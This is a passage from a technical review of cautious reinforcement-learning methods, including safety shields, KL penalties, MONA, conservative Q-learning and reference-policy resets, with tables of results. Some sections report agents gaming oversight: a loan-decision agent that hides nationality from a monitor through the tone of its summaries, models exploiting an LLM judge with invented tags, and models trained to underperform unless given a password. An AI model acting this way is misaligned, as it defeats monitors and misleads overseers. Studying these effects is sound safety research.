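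| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was suddenly removed had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, because the shield prevented them. All 1,867 of their violations came in the remaining 4,000 episodes, nearly half of which had a violation. A thousand episodes with the shield had not taught the agents to behave safely without it. They improved with further training, and afterwards had about half as many violations as agents that never had a shield.

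Gradual removal worked far better. The count of 27 violations during learning is low partly because the shield still blocked some unsafe actions as it faded, but the agents had only five violations after learning. This is probably because they received penalties for unsafe actions a few at a time, while most of their behaviour still led to the goal. Their rewards also stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield.

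We can't tell from these counts whether the agents learned to recognize danger or just a route that avoids it. Carr and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to the agents' early experience of reaching the goal, which fits the second explanation. An agent that knows only a safe route could still end up in danger if something pushed it off that route.

### Why the Snake agents did worse

Könighofer and colleagues found the opposite in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each junction, the shield uses a model of the opponent's behavior to estimate how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within 15 steps. With a threshold of 0.01, it blocks corridors where that probability is above 1%, unless no corridor is safer.

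The researchers trained four agents with rewards that encouraged risky attempts to cut off the opponent. One agent had no shield, one had an ordinary shield with a threshold of 0.01, and two had what the paper calls informed shields, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5. The informed shields also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

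| Shield during training | Wins with a shield | Wins without a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 913 | 870 | 43 |
| Ordinary, 0.01 | 906 | 698 | 208 |
| Informed, 0.01 | 919 | 776 | 143 |
| Informed, 0.5 | 925 | 741 | 184 |

With a shield in place, all four agents did about equally well. Without one, the agent trained behind an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent that had never had a shield, and its average reward was half as high. Removing the shield clearly did not bring its performance up to that of an agent trained without one. The gap is far too large to be chance over 1,000 games, although its size might differ somewhat in another training run.

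The first row shows the effect of a shield added only at deployment. The agent won 43 more times with the shield, and its wins fell back to 870 when the shield was removed.

Penalizing blocked actions helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the danger may be harder to learn with an informed shield, because it penalizes actions that might lead to a collision later instead of the moves that immediately cause one. The size of the penalty may also matter. The agent lost 100 points for a blocked action, the same as for losing the game, even when the strict shield blocked it for a 2% risk of collision.

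The two papers differ mainly in whether the agents could keep learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents played with fixed weights, so the test measured how well they managed immediately without the shield. Carr's agents had up to 4,000 more episodes to learn from their mistakes. They committed many violations after their shield was suddenly switched off, which suggests that they also depended on it at first.

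The comparison agents also differed. The Snake agent trained without a shield learned to win most of its games, but many of Carr's unshielded agents had trouble finding the goal. In a task where the agent must cross a grid without being caught by patrolling robots, one settled in a corner and scored -100, when the best possible score was 991. A training shield could improve results much more there than in Snake.

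Carr's agents recovered by retraining, which changed their weights and caused violations along the way. The results therefore don't show that an operator can safely remove a training shield just by switching it off. The violations did little harm in a simulation, but with a physical robot each one could be a crash. Könighofer and colleagues did not try switching the shield off gradually, so it is unclear whether that would have closed the gap in Snake. They recommend keeping the shield on after training.

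### When the model is wrong or the shield is too strict

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. If a floor is slippery and the model doesn't include slipping, the shield may permit a step that sends the agent down the stairs.

A shield's model doesn't always have to be exact. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield meant only to avoid bad states still works if its model includes events that can't happen, as long as it also includes every event that can. If the shield must also keep the agent able to reach its goal, the model has to include every possible event and no impossible ones. An imaginary door, for example, could make a dead end look like a way through. Neither result requires the model's probabilities to be right, but a shield with a risk threshold depends on them. In Snake, an opponent that changed its habits could make a corridor much more dangerous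 than the shield calculated.

The Snake shield also looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can let the agent into a position where every option is risky. Looking further ahead reduces this problem, but computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second on the researchers' computer, while looking nearly 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average.

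A shield that guards against every possible danger may block too much. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid. A shield that treated all of those cells as occupied would leave the agent little room to move, even though the obstacle can be in only one of them.

Strict shields also reduced the agents' reward in both sets of experiments. In Snake, a threshold of 0.01 kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave its opponent time to eat its own apples and win. In one of Carr's tasks, a rover with unpredictable movements has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield makes it turn back and recharge before it gets too far from a station. When episodes were very short, agents without a shield did better, because they took the risk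 and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. With longer episodes, the shielded rover had time for several attempts, and the unshielded agents' advantage disappeared.

An operator can respond to an over-strict shield by raising the threshold or by improving the model. Raising the threshold gives the agent more freedom everywhere, including where the shield was right. A more accurate model can allow good actions while still blocking dangerous ones, but it takes more work to build and may not be feasible for complex environments. The largest model in Carr's experiments had fewer than 6,000 states, and Pranger and Könighofer say their current software is restricted to small state spaces.

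## After cautious training, is the missing behaviour suppressed or never learned?

Removing the shield exposed gaps in what the Snake agents had learned. Other kinds of cautious training also produce agents that never use a good strategy, but the strategy may still be in the weights. It may be suppressed, meaning the policy can produce it but rarely does. It may be undervalued, meaning the policy proposes it but a learned value function scores it too low, so the agent picks something else. Or it may be unlearned, meaning the agent never tried it in training and nothing in the weights encodes it.

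| State of the strategy | What the agent contains | Decision-time changes that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | A policy that gives the strategy a low probability | More samples with a reliable checker, a different prompt, or a mixture with the reference policy |
| Undervalued | A policy that proposes the strategy and a value function that underrates it | Searching further ahead, or scoring real outcomes instead of estimates |
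| Unlearned | Nothing specific to the strategy | Outside help only, such as a worked example in the prompt or a search that builds new candidates, as in Diplomacy |

If each attempt produces a suppressed strategy with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p.

| Probability per attempt | Expected attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of success within 256 attempts |
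|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 92% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.03% |

An operator with a fast checker can find a strategy that the policy produces once in a hundred attempts without much sampling. A one-in-a-million strategy is impractical to find for most purposes, even though the policy can still produce it. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice whether a behaviour counts as suppressed or unlearned depends on how many attempts someone can make.

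Drawing more samples can make a strategy rarer when the value function undervalues it. Suppose the policy in the five-action example proposes D 4% of the time, but a value function that learned from cautious play scores D at 1.5 instead of 4. An agent that draws one action takes D 4% of the time, but one that draws ten and keeps the highest-scoring action takes D only about 0.1% of the time, because the ten almost always include an action with a higher score. Weakening a KL penalty also makes D rarer here, since the agent then relies more on the faulty scores. The remedy is to correct the score, for example by searching far enough ahead to reach a real outcome.

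### Tests that tell the states apart

The standard test for suppression is pass@k. The tester draws k answers to a problem and counts it as solved if at least one is correct. With success probability p per answer, the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

A high score at large k shows that the model could already produce correct answers, unless it got them by lucky guessing. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt still has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

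Changing the prompt is an easier test. If the same weights succeed on a reworded request, the model already had the ability, unless the new prompt revealed the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used this effect in reverse in their programming experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash already wrote good code, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. Some of the skill their agents gained must therefore have been in the weights from the start.

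Another test is to train the model on a few examples of the missing behaviour. A few examples can't teach a complex skill from nothing, so a fast recovery suggests that the skill was suppressed. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a small number of good demonstrations was often enough to bring back the hidden ability without the password. The researchers had hidden the ability deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary cautious training hides skills.

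A model may also improve quickly because it learns how to present its answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that models scored better on mathematics when the grader accepted a correct answer in any marked box. They suspect that short training runs partly teach a model to put its answer where the grader looks for it. A tester can check for this by measuring how much the same few examples improve a model that never had the skill.

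The undervalued state needs its own test, in which the agent carries out the strategy and the tester compares the result with the value function's prediction. No test can directly confirm that a strategy was never learned. A tester can only conclude that it is probably absent after many samples, several prompts and a little training have all failed to produce it. Shah and colleagues observe that developers still have no dependable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model completely, which is a reason to suspect suppression before absence.

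### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them more frequent?

A cautious agent has fully recovered when it matches one that trained boldly, so how much it has to recover depends on what bold training adds. If bold training mostly makes existing answers more frequent, repeated sampling can find most of what a language model lost by being held close to its reference policy.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds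 of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, without a KL penalty, and followed its progress. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
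|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Both trends can occur at once. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average success rate is 6% with one attempt per problem and almost 100% with 256. If training then raises the first problem's rate to 60% and lowers the second's to zero, the average rises to 30% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256.

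Yue and colleagues found little sign that the trained models had gained new abilities. On a 30-problem competition set, the original model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the original had missed. The researchers also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to check for lucky guesses. On an easier set of school problems, the original model gave at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly.

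Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They found that the original model gave the trained model's answers high probability, but they checked only two problems. They also compared models trained with six different algorithms. On new problems from the same source, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the original model at 256 attempts, and all six exceeded it on a separate, easier benchmark. These differences are about a point, but they don't fit a rule that training always narrows what a model can solve.

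Their sampling settings could also hide rare answers. They used a temperature of 0.6, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. They also kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a solution had to begin with a token of probability 0.01 and the only alternative had probability 0.99, these settings would rule the solution out. Because the settings apply at decision time, an operator could make the solution possible again by changing them.

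However, raising the temperature did not undo the effects of training. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as varied as the original's. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts than it had before, but still fewer than the original. In this case, the operator would need the original weights to recover the lost range of solvable problems.

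In one experiment relevant to cautious training, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Dymetman's analysis, in which the penalty preserves variety among correct answers, suggests the opposite should happen. One coefficient in one setup is weak evidence against that analysis, but the result shows that a model can stay close to a reference policy on average and still lose rare answers.

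### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can gain new abilities even as its total pass@256 score falls. Training usually draws about eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise pass@256. That training can still concentrate the model on a few favoured solutions and make it worse at other problems.

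In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, single-attempt accuracy across two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

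In a further experiment, they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks they tested. They then built Bayesian Boundary Gating, a method that gives most of its weight to such problems. The table compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Original model, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Original model, 256 attempts | Ordinary training, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
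|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

These results show that training doesn't have to narrow a model, but they are less convincing as evidence that it creates abilities. When all eight answers are wrong, training can only make those answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers the model could already write. A problem that goes from unsolved to solved may have had a success rate of one in a thousand before training. The gain on AIME 2025 also amounts to only about three problems.

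Two other papers disagree about whether RLVR can add new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the original model contains. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), training on hard problems can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't before, but makes it forget easier ones. The model forgets little on tasks unlike the training data, so the gains show in its total score there, but on heavily trained tasks the forgetting offsets them.

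Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the network's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every checkpoint. They conclude that the knowledge was there before training. That fits the 94.5% of problems the model could already solve, but the ability behind the extra 2.4 points could have been either suppressed or new.

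For models like these, most of the first-attempt improvement from reinforcement learning seems to come from answers the original model could already give. In Yue and colleagues' training run, the original solved 69.1% of new problems within 256 attempts, while the fully trained model solved 28.3% on a single attempt. To use the original this way, an operator would need to generate up to 256 answers per problem and pick out a correct one. A unit test can do that for code, but best-of-N selection with a learned reward model may choose an exploit. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained to imitate a stronger one solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts, so some useful reasoning was missing or very rare in the original. They leave open whether much larger reinforcement learning runs would eventually overtake the original too.

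### Variety lost in preference training

Training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability.

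They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, α · log π_ref(y), where α is the strength of the raters' bias. Putting this into the KL-penalized solution from the earlier section gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α equals β, then γ is 2. For two equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, training would raise the ratio of their probabilities from 9:1 to 81:1. This suppresses the rarer joke, and a smaller β suppresses it further.

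In this idealized model, the loss is reversible at decision time. Raising every answer's probability to the power 1/γ and rescaling gives

π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/(α + β))

which is the policy that unbiased ratings would have produced with a KL coefficient of α + β. The operator gets back the lost variety, but with a weaker preference for good answers than unbiased training at β would have given. Turning up a real model's temperature only approximates this, because temperature, like realignment, acts token by token.

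Zhang and colleagues use a prompt instead. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. On creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, measured by how much the answers differed in meaning. The prompt can also ask for answers below a chosen probability. Lowering that limit increased variety, so the limit works as a decision-time setting.

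They also followed a 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its training stages on a poem-writing task. The base model scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. Verbalized sampling kept it at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level, so at least that much of the variety was suppressed and still available. The test doesn't show whether the remaining third was lost or whether another prompt would have recovered it.

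Verbalized sampling may work because the model writes several answers in one reply and can avoid repeating itself, not because it states probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts averaged 1.83, a request for a plain list of five jokes 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a prompt that asked for all the answers covered 92.4% of the possible answers to simple questions with a small Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, counting up to 100 answers. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Either prompt can test for suppression, because neither changes the weights.

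Suppression can also limit later training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that if a model's samples collapse into versions of one solution, further training can reward only those versions. A strategy that was merely rare at the end of cautious training could then stay rare even if later training is less cautious.

### Multi-step strategies under myopic training

MONA is the cautious training method most likely to leave a strategy unlearned. Suppose a plan needs three unusual steps, each of which the agent takes with probability 0.01 and none of which has any benefit by itself. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the plan about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the plan more common by passing credit back from the final reward to the steps that led to it. MONA blocks that credit, so the plan stays rare unless the overseer approves of its individual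 steps.

Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps, which makes it much easier to discover an exploit by accident. In the programming task, MONA agents tried to exploit the task by writing easy tests, but training never reinforced this. They could probably still have written such tests after training.

Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

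The ordinary agent learned to get the applicant's nationality past the monitor through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and both agents almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalties. The results held across five training runs of each agent.

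A model's starting habits can limit what it discovers during training. In one version of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still avoided mentioning nationality openly and kept hiding it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

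MONA reduced measured reward in both tasks, but the designers did not want the agent to earn the reward it missed. Neither task contained a brilliant plan, like AlphaGo's Move 37, that the overseer would have failed to recognize, so the experiments don't measure how much performance is lost when MONA misses such plans. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could still exceed human performance, because an overseer can often recognize a good step without being able to think of it.

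The developer has to train with a longer horizon or change the approval signal to restore the missing credit. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model completed the task. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, though its own training was still myopic. Exploits therefore return easily once outcomes affect training. It is much less certain that a long and valuable plan would return as easily, because the agent would first have to come across it.

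### Agents that don't start from a language model

The evidence for suppression comes almost entirely from language models, which are first trained on a broad range of human text. Yue and colleagues point out that this pretraining helps a model find rewarded answers but also keeps it from trying unfamiliar ones, because most answers that depart from what it learned are nonsense. Agents for Go and Atari games often start from scratch and can keep improving through exploration, with no original model to limit them. If cautious training keeps such an agent out of part of the game, it has no earlier training that covers that part, so the missing strategies are more likely never to have been learned.

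Undervalued strategies are mainly a problem for agents that plan. A language model usually doesn't use a value function when it writes an answer, but the Diplomacy agents used one for every move. We can't tell from the mathematics results how often a value function underrates a good strategy.

The tests are also harder to run outside language models. A developer can quickly draw thousands of answers from a language model and check them automatically. A robot has to physically carry out each attempt and return to its starting position, without being damaged when it fails. At ten seconds per attempt, finding a one-in-a-million strategy would take about four months of continuous trials on average, so developers could run this test on most physical agents only in simulation.

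## What does it take to retrain a conservative agent into a bolder one?

When more samples, new prompts and looser settings all fail to produce a strategy, developers have to retrain the agent. Researchers have studied this most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as recordings of people operating a robot. The agent needs caution because it can't test its guesses by acting. It needs less caution if developers later let it act and keep learning, a step called online fine-tuning, but its performance often drops before it improves.

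### How conservative Q-learning lowers estimates

A Q-function, Q(s, a), is a value function that scores action a in situation s. An agent learns it by moving each estimate towards a target, which is the reward it received plus the estimated value of its next action. In offline learning, that next action comes from the new policy and may be rare or absent in the dataset. Some estimates for such actions will be too high by chance, and a policy that favours high estimates will choose those actions. An offline agent can't correct the estimates by trying the actions.

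Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty instead. Their method, CQL, looks for the Q-function that minimizes

α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] - E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) - target)²]

The ordinary squared term pulls estimates towards their targets. The first average covers the actions that the current policy π prefers, so minimizing the loss lowers their estimates. The second average covers the actions in the dataset and has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises their estimates. The coefficient α sets the strength of both effects.

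If the estimates are stored in a table, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target - α · (π(a)/π_ref(a) - 1)

where π_ref is the policy that produced the dataset. An action loses more value the more the new policy favours it compared with the dataset. The next table applies this to the five-action example, with the proxy rewards as targets and a current policy that gives every action a probability of 0.2.

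| Action | Target | Estimate at α = 0.05 | Estimate at α = 0.1 | Estimate at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| B | 2 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| C | 3 | 2.98 | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| D (rare good strategy) | 4 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| E (exploit) | 5 | 4.05 | 3.10 | -4.50 |

The exploit ranks first at α = 0.05, the rare good strategy at α = 0.1, and the familiar action C at α = 0.5. These rankings would change during training, because the deduction for an action grows as the policy gives it more probability.

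Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the agent's estimate of its policy's value is no higher than the true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. On many benchmark tasks, CQL achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

An operator can't edit α or the β of a KL penalty after training. The deductions also accumulate, because each target includes the estimate for the next step. If the deduction averages 0.1 per step and the agent discounts each reward by 1% per step of delay, the total deduction is 10.

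### Why further training can make the agent worse

If an agent's value estimates are all too low by the same amount, its choices are unaffected while the weights are frozen, because it only compares the estimates with each other. But learning from new experience can make it choose worse actions. Suppose its usual action is worth 10, but conservative training has lowered the estimate to 2. While exploring, the agent tries a mediocre action worth 5. The estimate for that action rises past 2 towards 5, and the policy switches to the worse action. The agent recovers once it has taken the better action often enough to correct that estimate too.

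*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a simulated robot that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. CQL and three other offline methods began online training with scores of about 0.5 out of 1. The other three improved slowly. CQL lost much of what it had learned, then recovered while its average estimate rose to a realistic level.

The researchers split an agent's shortfall into two parts:

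V* - V_π = (V* - max Q) + (max Q - V_π)

Here V* is the best achievable value, V_π is the value the current policy achieves, and max Q is the agent's highest estimate. Underestimates enlarge the first part and overestimates enlarge the second. Conservative training reduces the second part but enlarges the first.

Cal-QL limits the underestimates with a change to one line of code. In the part of the loss that pushes estimates down, it replaces Q(s, a) with

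max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

where V_ref(s) is the value of the policy that produced the dataset. Developers can estimate it by adding up the rewards that followed each recorded situation. Once an estimate falls below V_ref, the penalty stops pushing it down. If the people in the dataset earned 6 on average, the good action's estimate would stay at about 6 or above, and discovering an action worth 5 would no longer change the policy. An action worth 7 still could.

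Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, kitchen chores and object handling with a robotic hand. Scores range from 0 to 100. Regret is the average shortfall during online training, and its worst possible value is 1.

| Training | Score before online training | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then no penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
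| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid RL (no offline training phase, but uses the offline data) | none | 24 | 0.82 |
| Online training with no offline data | none | 4 | 0.96 |

The second row is the most direct attempt at reversal, since the developers dropped the penalty when online training began. This worked in the two medium-sized mazes, where scores rose from about 65 to 98, but in the three kitchen tasks scores fell from 71, 59 and 21 to 0, 1 and 6. Dropping the penalty probably exposed the agent to overestimates before it had enough experience to correct them.

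The last two rows are agents that never had conservative training. They did far worse with the same amount of online experience, mostly because these tasks give a reward only for success, which an untrained agent rarely achieves. On average, then, conservative training left no deficit. However, CQL left a clear gap in two of the robotic-hand tasks, while Cal-QL did not. When the hand had to move a ball to a target, Hybrid RL reached 99, CQL 69 and Cal-QL 98. When it had to turn a pen to a set position, Hybrid RL reached 54, CQL 13 and Cal-QL 99. A faster-learning version of Cal-QL also generally matched or exceeded the final performance of RLPD, a stronger method that trains online from the start, with less regret.

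Calibration helped more when the dataset was narrow. When the data came from a scripted controller that always took an ant-like robot from the same start to the same goal, CQL's estimates were far too low. Its performance dropped when online training began and did not recover, while Cal-QL had no drop. With more varied data, the two methods performed similarly, and Cal-QL's limit almost never applied.

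Calibration happens during the offline phase, so developers have to plan for it before they know whether they will want a bolder agent. If they have already trained an agent with plain CQL, they need the original dataset to redo that phase.

### The dip in later work

Later studies found cases that Cal-QL did not fix. *Policy Decorator* (2024) trained Cal-QL only on successful demonstrations, and performance still fell early in online training. With no failures in the data, the agent has little basis for telling bad actions from good ones. Long tasks with rare rewards made the drop worse, because an agent that had lost its skill no longer reached the rewards it needed to relearn that skill.

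Developers may also want to stop using the old data, because continuing to train on it takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) measured agents at short intervals after the old data was dropped, and found that performance dipped at first and then recovered. It suggests that the dip may be inevitable in this setting, because the agent meets situations it has never seen. It also cites a general result that, without the old data, every method will show an initial drop for at least some combination of environment and dataset.

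*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) found that many methods either performed worse at first or learned very slowly, sometimes hardly at all. The paper's own method allows more exploration only as the agent's measured performance justifies it, and it learned fast with much smaller drops in performance. Gradually removing a safety shield worked in a similar way.

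Another approach is to make the value estimates less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) calculate targets over several recorded steps instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the dataset. They report better offline results than single-step methods and say it also helps with later online training.

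If a physical robot's performance dips even briefly during retraining, it could drop objects or collide with things. A developer can limit this risk by retraining in simulation or by using the old policy until the new one performs better.

### Resetting the reference policy

Language models seldom have a value function to correct, but a KL penalty can also hold back their training. As a model improves, it moves away from its reference policy, and the growing penalty eventually cancels most of the reward's effect. Prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), a recipe from researchers at NVIDIA, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. This drops the divergence to zero, so the reward can change the model again.

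Each reset weakens the original caution. If a first round of training reaches its ideal policy, the second starts from there:

π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)

Ideally, i full rounds at β therefore give the same result as one round at β/i, so two rounds are equivalent to one at β/2. In the five-action example with β = 2, the true value is 1.85 after one round, 1.57 after two and -0.97 after four. The coefficient in the training code stays at 2 throughout, so someone who checked only that number would not notice the agent becoming less cautious.

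NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long training run of this kind. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. When scores on held-out problems stopped improving or fell, they reset the reference policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

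The report gives average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. It is also hard to tell how much the resets contributed, because after several of them the researchers also changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per problem. The clearest evidence comes from the first reset. When the first run continued unchanged, programming scores dropped sharply, but after a reset with the same training setup, scores kept improving.

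### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If i rounds at β have the same ideal result as one round at β/i, developers might as well choose a smaller β from the start. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model as a proxy for true value to measure how often each model's summary beat a human-written one.

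| Model | Fixed reference policy | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference policy. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference policy helped, but not as much. Ackermann and colleagues think resets work better because of the path training takes. Within each round, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries after the reward had levelled off. A reset then keeps the next round close to that policy, while a weaker penalty still pulls training back towards the original one.

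The advantage did not carry over to a second dataset of general instructions. With resets, three sizes of Qwen model won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

An early KL penalty can help a model that later trains without one. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma model to write database queries. With no penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy soon stopped rising. When the penalty's weight, β, started at 0.005, dropped to 0.001 after 40 steps and went to zero after 80, the model's choices stayed more varied and it kept improving for longer. It outperformed the model trained with no penalty, though the comparison covered only one small model and one kind of task.

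Whether a developer should relax the penalty depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on school mathematics, with rewards from either a fixed rule that checked the answer or a small language model that judged it. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
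| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and barely affected the larger one's. With the judge, removing the penalty left the larger model far worse than before training. In these experiments, models trained without the penalty learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags.

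Gradient regularization is the researchers' own replacement for the KL penalty. It maximizes

J - γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength. This steers training away from policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly, on the theory that exploits tend to be sharp peaks. It doesn't tie the model to its starting point, so a developer could remove one kind of caution without going unprotected. It would not help against an exploit that earns a high reward over a broad, flat region. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because the researchers did not tune β for the mathematics tasks, although they did not tune γ either.

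### What prolonged training gains and loses

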